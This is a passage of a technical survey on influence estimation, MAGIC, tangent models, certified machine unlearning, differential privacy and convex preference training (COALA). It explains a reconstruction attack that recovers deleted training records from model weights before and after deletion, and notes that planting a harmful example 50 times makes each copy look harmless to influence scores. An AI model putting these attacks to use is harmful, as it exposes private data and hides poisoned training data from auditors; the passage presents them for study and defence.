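In an LQF experiment on Oxford Flowers, with 1,020 training images, Achille and colleagues scored each image by its informativeness, the average squared change in the model's validation outputs when that image is left out. They used the measure from *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021). Flowers that are easy to confuse, such as hibiscus and petunia, scored highest. Flowers with a distinctive shape, and near-duplicate images, scored lowest. When Achille and colleagues dropped growing numbers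 of images and retrained, accuracy fell faster if they removed the most informative images than if they removed the least informative.

This supports the ranking as a whole, but it is a weak test of the formula because any score that picked out difficult images might pass it. Squaring the change also removes its direction, so the experiment could not have revealed the sign error in the published formula for the weights. The other published mistake, which turns 1/(1 − h) into 1/(1 + h), would have lowered the score of an image with leverage 0.5 to a ninth of its correct value, but the broad pattern might still have appeared.

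Achille and colleagues never compare a predicted output with a retrained model's output for a single example. This test would take little compute with 1,020 images. The developer could remove a few dozen images one at a time, continue training from the old optimum each time, and plot the actual changes against the predicted ones. The comparison would measure the combined error from K-FAC and incomplete convergence.

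### MAGIC: differentiating through a whole run

The strongest rival needs no convexity. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute influence in an ordinary network by differentiating backward through every step of its training:

1. Fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice. The final model then depends only on the importance of each example.
2. Train as usual, saving enough to recreate the weights and the optimizer's running averages at any step.
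3. Compute the gradient of the query's value with respect to the final weights.
4. Go back one step. Reload the state and the batch from that point, and use the gradient to calculate how a small change in each example's importance in that step would have changed the query's value. Then convert the gradient into one with respect to the state before the step.
5. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions from all the steps that used it.

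The result is the exact influence for that run. Of the sources of error that Bae and colleagues found, only linearization remains, because the method still uses a rate of change to estimate the effect of removing an example completely.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, and on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned with LoRA to follow instructions. With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual values, which a high LDS doesn't require. The score declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the query's value doesn't change linearly as the importances fall.

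One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so these results are for sizable random groups. Predictions for a single image may be better, since the change is smaller, but Ilyas and Engstrom do not report testing this.

The method also requires smooth training, meaning a small change in the importances changes the influences only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, though the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. Smoothness may be easier to achieve in fine-tuning, because it already starts from trained weights.

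MAGIC's main drawback is that each query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. A single query for ResNet-9 takes 15 minutes on one GPU, while the earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time barely grows with the number of queries, so MAGIC loses its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

### Many queries and long runs

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share the computation across many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward run can process a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single query. They made a limited number of backward runs with well-chosen mixtures, then estimated each query's influences from the part that these runs captured.

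They first measured exact MAGIC again, with 500 queries and 300 retrained models for each removal fraction:

| Method, with 500 queries | ResNet-9, 1% removed | ResNet-9, 5% removed | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MAGIC, 500 backward runs | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Mixtures, 100 backward runs | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mixtures, 50 backward runs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

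Cutting the compute by a factor of ten loses more than half of the correlation, so for now the compute needed for accurate answers still grows with the number of queries. The near-perfect scores for exact MAGIC on the language model matter more for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues attributed only the fine-tuning of that 92-million-weight model, on 2,048 short texts, whereas they trained ResNet-9 from scratch. MAGIC seems to work well for short runs from a good starting point, which is where a tangent model would compete with it.

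Predicting an example's effect is much harder over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. For a model with 86 million weights, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% for each training step it was propagated back through. At that rate it grows by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the full 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, close to chance. Over windows of only 100 steps, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for a model with 152 million weights.

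Lee and colleagues compared the scores of the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rank correlation was never above 0.09, even though each set of scores predicted the effects of retraining well within its own run. Patterns across types of data did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random.

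### One run or one optimum

These results show that "influence" means different things in the two methods. MAGIC predicts what a particular run would have produced without an example, given the same seed and data order, while the convex formula predicts how the optimum would move, regardless of which run led to it.

The three-example problem from earlier shows the difference. Take one pass without a penalty, with a step size of 0.5, and query the amount that the model adds to the pretrained output on an input with gradient features (1, 0). Removing one example changes that amount as follows:

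| Removed example | Run in order 1, 2, 3 | Run in order 3, 2, 1 | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.50 | +0.33 |

MAGIC would give the exact figures for each run in this small case, because each example appears only once and the outcome is linear in its importance. But example 2 has a large effect in one order and none in the other. Example 3 lowers the output at the optimum but raises it in both runs, which stop well short of convergence.

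The more useful answer depends on the purpose. Someone investigating a harmful output from a deployed model needs to know what happened in the run that produced it, and MAGIC addresses that. A client who asks whether a batch of data is worth paying for, or a regulator who asks what a dataset contributes, probably doesn't want an answer that changes when the developer shuffles the data. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would give a more general answer, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of seeds.

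For a tangent model at its minimum, the two questions have the same answer. The formula also needs no record of the training run. The curvature is the same for every query, so the developer approximates its inverse only once. For each query, they apply that inverse to the gradient features and make one pass over the training data, using Jacobian-vector products to compute each example's inner product. MAGIC needs 3 to 5 complete training runs to produce the same list.

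If the kernel matrix fits in memory, the developer can avoid the K-FAC approximation too. For 10,000 examples with 10 outputs, the matrix takes up 80 gigabytes. Factoring it takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, and each later solve takes about 10¹⁰, roughly 30,000 times fewer. The developer still has to compute the matrix first.

### Why single effects don't add up

A client may want to know the effect of a whole group of examples, such as all those from one supplier. Adding up the individual effects doesn't give the group's effect, even when each one is exact, as the three-example problem showed.

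The removal formula multiplies each example's gradient features by eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), the retrained model's error on the removed example. In that problem, with λ = 1, this error is 0.6 for example 1 and 0.5 for example 3 when each is removed alone. When both are removed, the error on each is 1, because neither remains to help fit the other. Adding the separate effects uses 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 1, so it underestimates the effect of removing both.

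*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact correction for removing a group of examples from a linear regression. It uses a matrix with the leverage of each removed example on the diagonal and the cross-leverage gᵢ·H⁻¹gⱼ of each pair elsewhere. Subtracting this matrix from the identity, inverting the result and multiplying by the vector of the group's current errors gives the retrained model's errors on the whole group. For 100 removed examples with one output each, the matrix is only 100 by 100, so the correction adds little computation once the developer has H⁻¹gᵢ for each example. The same algebra holds with a ridge penalty.

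The cross-leverages can push the total in either direction. Two examples may partly cancel, so that removing both has less effect than removing one. Duplicates amplify each other. If the dataset contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, this is 6 times, where simple addition gives 2. With 50 copies and a leverage of 0.019 each, it is about 980 times. A provider who plants a harmful example 50 times could therefore make every copy look almost harmless in a list of individual influences. The low scores of near-duplicate flowers in the LQF experiment have the same cause, and they don't mean that the developer could safely drop every copy.

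Hu and colleagues got better results by removing the most influential example, recalculating all the scores and repeating. Harutyunyan and colleagues likewise found that recalculating after every 5% of images removed kept accuracy much higher than using the original ranking throughout. But this approach can still miss a cluster of similar examples, since it scores them one at a time.

MAGIC has no equivalent of the group formula and predicts a group's effect by adding up the influences of its individual examples. In the run with order 1, 2, 3, it would predict that removing examples 1 and 3 lowers the queried output by 0.5, while the actual drop is 0.75. Hu and colleagues also question the LDS because a method may score well on it partly by sharing its assumption that effects add up. A tangent model has a clear advantage in predicting group effects if its developer can compute the curvature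 accurately enough.

### Using a tangent model to explain another network

A developer might deploy an ordinary fine-tuned network and use its tangent model only to estimate influence. This would preserve the network's accuracy, but the estimates would describe the tangent model rather than the deployed network.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this directly. They removed each of 1,000 training images in turn, retrained an ordinary network, and measured how much its validation outputs changed. They then correlated the size of these changes with the sizes predicted by a tangent model and by influence functions:

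| Network | Penalty | Tangent model | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | No | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | Yes | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | No | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | Yes | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Small network from scratch, digits | No | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Small network from scratch, digits | Yes | 0.07 | 0.41 |

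Pretraining clearly helps, and correlations near 0.9 are good enough to find the images that matter most. The comparison used only the sizes of the changes, so it didn't test whether the tangent model predicted their direction correctly. A penalty should keep the network closer to its tangent point and so improve the approximation. It did for ResNet-18, but the correlation for ResNet-50 dropped to 0.52, so a developer can't assume that a good result on one network will carry over to a similar one.

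The data were also easy for a network pretrained on ImageNet. The tangent model's influence estimates are probably least reliable on tasks distant from ImageNet, such as telling aircraft models apart, where it also loses the most accuracy.

One of the methods that MAGIC outperformed, TRAK, estimates influence by linearizing the network around its final weights. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. TRAK also compresses the gradients, so linearization may not be the only cause. But the poor results on Gemma-2B suggest that even fine-tuning a language model can be hard to approximate with a linear model.

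Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, found another sign of this in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights. The tangent kernel is symmetric, so a small gradient step on text A should change the loss on text B by as much as a step on B changes the loss on A. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on one short text each and measured each copy's loss on all the other texts. The effects were generally asymmetric, whereas the same kind of test on a small image network gave roughly symmetric effects. The kernel alone would therefore not have predicted what the fine-tuning steps did to Phi-3. The asymmetry alone doesn't prove that Phi-3 left the linear range, because optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient and can break the symmetry even in a tangent model.

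## Deletion experiments and privacy attacks

A developer can undo a round of fine-tuning in any network by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, so convexity offers no advantage here. In a tangent model, this means setting the weight change to zero. Golatkar and colleagues list this as a benefit of their design, but deleting a LoRA adapter has the same effect.

Partial removal is harder than full rollback. If one of 1,000 customers leaves, the developer has no saved copy of the weights trained on only the other 999, unless the departing customer's data came last. In the three-example problem, full rollback takes the weights from (0.625, 1.125) to (0, 0), while removing only example 3 should take them to (0.5, 1). For squared loss, the removal formula gives that point exactly. With other losses, or when the network is too large to compute its curvature exactly, some error remains, and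 the developer has to limit or mask it.

### One Newton step plus noise

Guo and colleagues define certified removal, which quantifies the tolerance in approximate unlearning. For any set of possible models, the probability that the removal procedure produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small number δ. The same must hold with the two procedures swapped. A small ε means that their resulting models are hard to tell apart. Both procedures must involve some randomness, because two fixed models are easy to tell apart even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place.

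To remove data from a linear classifier, Guo and colleagues take one Newton step on the loss of the remaining data. With cross-entropy, the step leaves a small error and a nonzero gradient. To hide the error, they add a random linear term to the loss before training. They keep a running total of the leftover gradients from all removals, and once the total exceeds what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

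Other methods add the noise to the weights after the step. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a standard formula for its size. If the weights are at most Δ from the retrained ones, each weight gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation

Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is 4.8Δ. In the earlier cross-entropy problem with one weight, removing an example should move the weight from 0.675 to 0.401, and a Newton step gives 0.399. The leftover gradient is 0.0025 and λ is 1, so the earlier distance bound puts the weight within 0.0025 of the retrained value. Noise of 4.8 × 0.0025 = 0.012 hides this error and is small next to the 0.27 change from removing the example.

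The result is much worse with a small penalty. If λ and the length of the leftover gradient are both 0.001, the distance bound is 1, so every weight needs noise of 4.8. That much noise on a single weight is nearly twice the length of the entire weight change in the earlier RoBERTa run. Certification therefore requires either a much stronger penalty than those in LQF or a much smaller gradient than training normally reaches.

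*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the definition by letting the certificate fail for a small share of possible training datasets. For the rest, the certificate covers every group of removed examples up to a chosen size. A person who requests deletion has to trust that the developer's dataset isn't one of the exceptions.

### Mixed-linear forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues built a deletion procedure around a tangent model. The developer divides the data in advance into core data, such as ImageNet, which never have to be forgotten, and user data, which people may later ask to remove. The developer then trains an ordinary network on the core data with cross-entropy and uses the resulting core weights as the tangent point. User data affect only the user weights, which are the changes to the core weights that minimize a squared loss with a ridge penalty.

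To remove some examples, the developer subtracts the Newton step v = H⁻¹g, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the remaining data's loss at the current user weights. The procedure finds v by minimizing a second quadratic function,

½vᵀHv − g·v.

The function's gradient, Hv − g, is zero exactly at the v that the developer needs. The developer never has to compute H itself, because vᵀHv is a sum of squared Jacobian-vector products over the remaining examples, plus the penalty's contribution. Deleting example 3 from the three-example problem gives the function v₁² + v₂² − 0.25v₁ − 0.25v₂, which has its minimum at v = (0.125, 0.125). Subtracting this v from (0.625, 1.125) gives (0.5, 1).

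Minimizing this function is equivalent to continuing to train on the remaining data, except in how the developer estimates the gradient. The procedure computes g once over all the remaining data and uses random batches only for the term with H. That term is zero at the start and stays small if few examples are removed, so the batches add little noise. For the same number of steps, this procedure gave a lower test error and left less information about the removed data than ordinary continued training. A developer could also continue training an ordinary network on the remaining data, but its loss has no single minimum, so nothing guarantees that the influence of the deleted examples will fade.

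The main experiments used a ResNet-50 with only its final layers linearized. After 50 passes of training, Golatkar and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data in ten requests of 1% each. They report that two to three passes per request were enough, a speedup of 16 to 25 times over retraining. The detailed settings list three passes for three of the datasets and four for the other three, which gives a speedup of about 12 to 17 times. The speedup is this large only if the developer must act on each request immediately. Ten requests at three passes each take 30 passes, while collecting the requests and retraining once would take 50.

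They compared the result with models retrained from scratch on the remaining data, using several measures:

- the error on the removed, remaining and test images
- the difference between the two models' output probabilities
- the success of an attack that guesses from the model's confidence whether an image was in the training set
- the number of training steps the model needs to relearn the removed images.

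On these measures, the procedure's results closely matched retraining's. Those of the original model and an older method that only adds noise did not, and the difference was clearest in relearning time. Removing 10% of the images at random is a fairly mild test, because a retrained model will have seen many similar ones. Removing a whole class is a harder test. Golatkar and colleagues tried this on Caltech-256 and Aircrafts, and the procedure again did better than the alternatives.

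Adding more noise removes more information but raises the test error. The useful range for the noise setting was between 0.00001 and 0.001. The penalty involves a similar trade-off, but the published results show only part of it. The comparison in which the tangent model nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning used a penalty of 0.00001. The deletion experiments used 0.0005 or 0.001, which is 50 to 100 times larger, because stronger curvature makes forgetting easier. The good accuracy and the good forgetting therefore come from different models.

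For birds and aircraft, Golatkar and colleagues also put a random 30% of the task's training images into the core data. On Aircrafts, this lowered the test error and made forgetting easier. It could help with the distant tasks on which tangent models do worst, but only if the developer has relevant data that nobody will ever ask to remove.

### What the information bound assumes

Golatkar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information the final weights can reveal about the removed data. They show that this information is at most the average squared distance between the weights after removal and the retrained weights, divided by the variance of the noise. A developer could estimate this distance directly only by retraining, which the procedure is meant to avoid, so the proof also bounds the distance in advance.

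The proof assumes a squared loss, a fixed learning rate, and original training that ran long enough to get close to the minimum. The limit it proves does not grow with the number of deletion requests, because each removal moves the weights towards the new optimum and shrinks the errors left by earlier ones.

The proof's weakness is that the guaranteed shrinkage can be very slow. Apart from a term for the randomness of the batches, each step is guaranteed to multiply the squared distance by 1 − μ²/β², where μ is the strength of the penalty and β is the largest curvature of any single example's loss. If β is only 1 and μ is 0.001, each step shrinks the squared distance by one part in a million. Four passes over 5,000 images in batches of 64 take about 300 steps, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.03%. At such settings the bound is far too loose to be useful. The experiments also departed from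 the proof's assumptions by using momentum and halving the learning rate after each pass. The comparisons with retrained models are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

The bound is also an average over the removed data, so an unusual record could leak more than the average. Certified removal is stricter because it applies to each deletion request separately.

### Subtracting a shard

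Liu and colleagues avoid approximation by dividing the training set into shards, training a separate tangent model on each from the same tangent point, and averaging the weight changes. Because the models are linear in the weights, the combined model's output is exactly the average of their outputs. To delete an example, the developer removes its shard's weight change from the average. The deletion is exact and requires no extra training, even if the shard models never converged.

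The averaged model is not the one that training on all the data would give. In the three-example problem with one example per shard, the separate optima are (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.667, 0.667). Their average is (0.389, 0.556), well short of the joint optimum of (0.625, 1.125). For real tasks, the accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | Tangent model, all data | 10 shards | 50 shards | Classification layer only, all data |
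|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 89.0 | 86.5 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Aircrafts | 62.2 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 67.2 | 58.4 | 41.5 | 57.4 |
| Average of seven datasets | 84.3 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 81.6 |

With 50 shards, the tangent model loses 8.6 points before any deletion request. It loses accuracy on Cars because the dataset has only about 8,100 training images of 196 car models, so each shard contains fewer images than there are classes. Training only the classification layer on all the data does slightly better on average than the tangent model does with even ten shards. That training problem is also convex, and small enough for a developer to handle deletions with a Newton step.

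Dropping 25 of the 50 shards reduced accuracy by a further 4.0 points. This is a modest loss for half the data, but about 34 deletion requests, each for one randomly chosen example, are enough to hit 25 different shards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction does not scale to many requests. Their alternative is to retrain the affected shard on its remaining examples, which takes about a fiftieth of the time of full retraining. Removing half of the whole dataset this way reduced accuracy by 6.2 points.

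SISA, an older method, also trains a separate model on each shard, but combines the models' predictions instead of their weights. The tangent models were more accurate on every dataset and for every number of dropped shards, by 11.0 points on average. They also need less compute to run, since SISA has to run every shard's model on each query. SISA's removals are just as exact, so linearity improves the combined model rather than the deletion.

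### Adapters in language models

The same idea works for language models, even without convexity. A developer can freeze the base model and train a separate LoRA adapter for each client. The developer can then remove a client's data by deleting that client's adapter, or remove one document by retraining the adapter on the client's other documents. If each client's queries use only that client's adapter, these removals don't change other clients' answers.

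This doesn't help if one model has to learn from everyone. In that case, the developer could train a single adapter on one slice of the data after another, saving a copy after each. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before its slice and retrains from there without the example. With ten equal slices and a randomly chosen example, this repeats 55% of the training on average. The copies take little space. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the matrix.

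Merging separately trained adapters is less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained image models on separate shards, averaged their weights, and compared the results for LoRA and tangent models. With ten shards, LoRA's accuracy was 85.5% on indoor scenes and the tangent model's was 86.9%. On Cars, LoRA's was 21.4% and the tangent model's was 58.4%. With 50 shards, accuracy on Cars fell to 5.2% for LoRA and 41.5% for the tangent model. Deleting an adapter from the average is still exact, but the merged model may be too inaccurate to use. A tangent model is therefore most useful when the developer needs to combine many contributors' data in one model and later remove some of it.

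### Removal after the training data are gone

All of these methods except shard or adapter deletion need the remaining data, which a developer may not have if, for instance, another company trained the model. At an exact optimum, the gradients of the deleted and remaining data cancel, so the developer can compute the gradient in the Newton step from the deleted examples alone and lacks only the Hessian.

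Basaran and colleagues estimate the Hessian from a substitute dataset and add more noise the further its distribution is from that of the original data. Calculating that distance would require the original data, so they estimate it from the trained model. They also tune several constants, including the strength of the curvature, in their bound for each experiment instead of proving values for them. They acknowledge that the resulting certificates may be only approximate.

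Accuracy fell only slightly in most of their tests, which removed 10% of the data from linear classifiers. On one version of Caltech-256, test accuracy was 74.1% after retraining, 73.0% after removal with the original data and 72.8% after removal with the substitute. When they removed an entire CIFAR-10 class from a mixed-linear network, it still classified 5.1% of that class's images correctly with the substitute data and 4.2% with the original data. Golatkar and colleagues' target in their own class-removal tests was 100% error on the removed class.

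Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, use no substitute dataset. They make small random changes to the weights, assume that the loss on the remaining data changes by about as much as the loss on the deleted data, and find the Hessian that best fits these changes. With enough symmetric random changes, the best fit is the curvature of the loss on the deleted data. This is a reasonable substitute for the curvature on the remaining data if the deleted examples are a large random sample, but a poor one if the deletion is a single unusual record.

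Both methods rely on converged training, because the gradients cancel only at the optimum. A reviewer without the remaining data can check little, because computing the gradient of the remaining loss requires that data.

### Recovering the deleted record

Even a perfect removal can expose the deleted data to anyone who has both versions of the model. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that reveals only the sum of its training records. An attacker can learn little about any single record from one sum, but can recover the deleted record exactly by subtracting the sum after the deletion from the sum before it.

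Ridge regression has almost the same weakness. In the three-example problem, removing example 3 lowers each weight by 0.125. Multiplying this difference by the Hessian gives

3 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.125 = 0.5

for the first weight, and the same for the second. The result, (0.5, 0.5), points in the direction of the deleted example's features, (1, 1). The Hessian is necessary in general. Removing example 1 changes the weights by (0.225, −0.075), up to sign, which doesn't look like its features at all, but multiplying by the Hessian gives (0.6, 0), the direction of (1, 0).

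This follows from the removal formula. Multiplying it by the Hessian cancels the inverse Hessian and leaves the deleted example's features times the new model's error on that example. If the attacker knows the value of any one feature, they can work out the error. Most models have such a feature, because the gradient with respect to the output layer's bias is always 1. The attacker can then recover the label. The error on example 3 is 0.5 and the new model's output is 1.5, so the label was 2.

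Bertran, Tang and colleagues carried out this attack on real data in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024). The attacker has the weights from before and after the deletion and some public data from the same distribution, but none of the training data. The attacker uses the public data to estimate the Hessian. In each test, the model after deletion came from full retraining, so the attack does not depend on a flawed deletion.

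For ridge regression on US census data, Bertran and colleagues recovered the deleted records almost perfectly, although the attacker ignored the penalty and had only an estimate of the Hessian. A strong membership attack, which only tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, did little better than guessing when given a single version of the model, so the deletion request created most of the risk.

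The attack also works on a linear model trained on fixed features, such as a new last layer on a pretrained network. The attacker recovers the deleted example's features, then searches for an input that produces them. In tests on small images with 4,096 fixed random features, many reconstructions clearly resembled the deleted images. This was true even with cross-entropy loss, for which the calculation is only approximate.

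A tangent model of a pretrained network fits the same description, with gradient features in place of the fixed ones, but Bertran and colleagues did not attack one. It would be harder to attack in one respect, because estimating curvature for millions of weights from public data is difficult. However, randomness gives an ordinary network some protection that a tangent model lacks. Retraining an ordinary network with a new seed changes the weights for many reasons unrelated to the deleted record, which probably hides the record's effect. A tangent model's unique optimum makes it easy to audit, but also makes it easier to attack, because the deletion is the only reason its weights change.

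Noise for certified removal hides the difference between the model after removal and a retrained model. It isn't designed to prevent this attack, which compares the models before and after removal. The random term that Guo and colleagues add to the loss is the same for both models, so with squared loss it cancels out of the attacker's calculation. The bound from Golatkar and colleagues likewise covers only an attacker who sees the new weights but not the old ones.

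A developer can make the attack harder by processing deletion requests in groups. If examples 1 and 3 are deleted together, the attacker's calculation gives the sum of their features, (2, 1), and the attacker needs more information to separate them. Keeping the weights private also helps, but may not be enough for every kind of model. Gao and colleagues recovered deleted images from a nearest-neighbor classifier just by querying it, and deleted sentences from simple language models that predict each word from the previous one or two.

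### Differential privacy and its cost

The usual defense is differential privacy, which requires training to give nearly the same distribution of models with or without any single example, with closeness measured by the same ε and δ as in certified removal. Gao and colleagues show that a strong enough version blocks all their attacks. The model after deletion was not trained on the deleted record, so only the earlier model can reveal it, and differential privacy limits how much that model reveals. The defense requires fresh, secret noise in each training run.

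The standard training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise at every step. Liu and colleagues used it to train the last attention block of a vision transformer, both in its tangent form and in the ordinary way. Their accuracy figures, with results from the separate non-private experiments for comparison, were:

| Dataset and privacy level | Tangent block | Ordinary block | Classification layer only |
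|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no privacy | 89.0 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| Birds, ε = 8 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| Birds, ε = 1 | 46.3 | 11.0 | 44.9 |
| Cars, no privacy | 67.2 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| Cars, ε = 8 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 26.2 |
| Cars, ε = 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Under differentially private training, the tangent block is clearly better than the ordinary one, but training the classification layer alone does about as well as the tangent block. When Liu and colleagues trained only the block's normalization parameters, ordinary training nearly matched the tangent version, with 82.1% against 82.4% on birds at ε = 8. So the number of trained weights seems to matter more than convexity, because private training adds noise to every additional weight.

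The privacy guarantee greatly reduces accuracy on Cars, the harder task, even at weak settings. At ε = 8, accuracy drops by 40 points, though one example can still make some outcomes almost 3,000 times as likely. At ε = 1, where that factor is 2.7, the model is nearly useless on Cars. More training data would reduce the accuracy loss because each example would have less influence on the model. The guarantee is also weaker for groups of related records, and for 100 records the guaranteed ε is 100 times as large.

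Differential privacy also conflicts with auditing. The developer has to keep the noise and the seed that generates it secret, because an attacker who had either could subtract the noise. But without them a reviewer can't replay the fine-tuning exactly, and the noisy weights won't pass a strict gradient test. The reviewer would have to see the noise in confidence or accept a cryptographic proof that the developer added it correctly.

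### Pretraining data stay

None of these methods removes anything from the tangent point, so information from pretraining remains even if the weight change is zero. Golatkar and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that the core data and the data to be forgotten never overlap.

That assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Stanford Dogs, one of their test datasets, takes its images from ImageNet, which was also the core dataset. Some of the "forgotten" images were probably in the pretraining data, and if so, the core weights still reflect them. Language model developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because a document that a client wants removed may also have been on the public web when the base model was trained. Removing it completely would change the tangent point and therefore every gradient feature, so the developer would have to refit the weight change from scratch.

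## Language models and safety training

Unlike a classifier, which answers with a single output, a language model answers with a long series of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. Developers use safety training to control how the model responds to requests they haven't seen, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. A convex objective makes the fitted weights predictable, but the model's behavior also depends on the request and the tokens it has already generated.

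### Which objectives stay convex

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a tangent model the logits are linear in the weight change u. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that the developer supplies, and its loss for each token is

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z,

where the zⱼ are the logits of all possible tokens and z is the logit of the supplied one. This is convex in the logits and therefore in u. The length of the answer makes no difference, because the text is fixed in advance. With a ridge penalty, supervised fine-tuning of a tangent language model has exactly one optimum.

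Preference training is harder to make convex. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. If both answers are single tokens, the normalizing sums in their log-probabilities cancel and the loss is convex. In longer answers, the tokens after the first follow different text, so the sums no longer cancel, and the rejected answer's sum enters with the wrong sign for convexity. Suppose the rejected answer's second token has logit 0, its only competitor has logit u, and everything else cancels. With DPO's scaling factor set to 1, the loss is log(1 + 1/(1 + eᵘ)), which is 0.684 at u = −4 and 0.405 at u = 0. A convex function could be at most 0.545 at the midpoint, u = −2, but the loss there is 0.632, so it is not convex.

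### COALA

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, avoid this problem by modeling only which of two answers wins a comparison. Their method, COALA, has four steps in the main experiments:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the dataset in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Run the training texts through the frozen model and save the last layer's activations, which are 4,096 numbers per text for Llama-3.1-8B.
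3. Train a small two-layer network on these activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.
4. Freeze the small network's first layer and refit its second layer with a logistic loss for preferences.

Only the last two steps are convex. The network in step 3 uses ReLU units, which switch off for negative inputs. Once the developer fixes which training examples switch a unit on, the unit's output is linear in its weights. The convex version gives each on/off pattern its own weights, constrains those weights to be consistent with the pattern, and penalizes the weights' length. There are far too many patterns to include them all, so COALA samples some. A developer would have to declare this random choice too.

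Step 4 is a logistic regression without a ridge penalty. It has no bad local minima, but the best weights need not be unique. If the features separate all the training pairs perfectly, there is no minimum, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss. Feng and Pilanci prove fast convergence for accelerated gradient descent but use AdamW in their experiments. A developer who wanted the guarantees described earlier would have to add a ridge penalty to the loss and train to convergence.

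COALA uses the small trained network to adjust the frozen model's choice of every fifth token. The frozen model supplies likely next tokens, and the network scores the text so far with each candidate added. COALA rescales these scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, adjusts the candidates' probabilities accordingly, and samples one. Feng and Pilanci stress that the network's probabilities concern comparisons between answers. The probability of a whole text still comes mostly from the frozen model.

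The rescaling is a safety weakness because it keeps only the relative scores. If every candidate continues a harmful answer, one of them still gets a 1. With two candidates, a score difference of 0.001 has the same effect as a difference of 5, so a tiny error in the weights can change the text.

Feng and Pilanci tested six models with 82 million to 8 billion weights on four datasets: synthetic tutoring conversations, film reviews, and two general collections of rated answers, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The sets ranged from 7,708 to 65,606 preference pairs. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against GPT-4's answers, with a language model as judge and a correction for length:

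| Model and dataset | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tutoring | 40.9 | 40.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 27.6 | 21.8 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B, tutoring | 24.6 | 24.2 | 17.0 | 6.8 |
| Dolphin-7B, tutoring | 40.8 | 34.7 | 25.1 | 17.4 |

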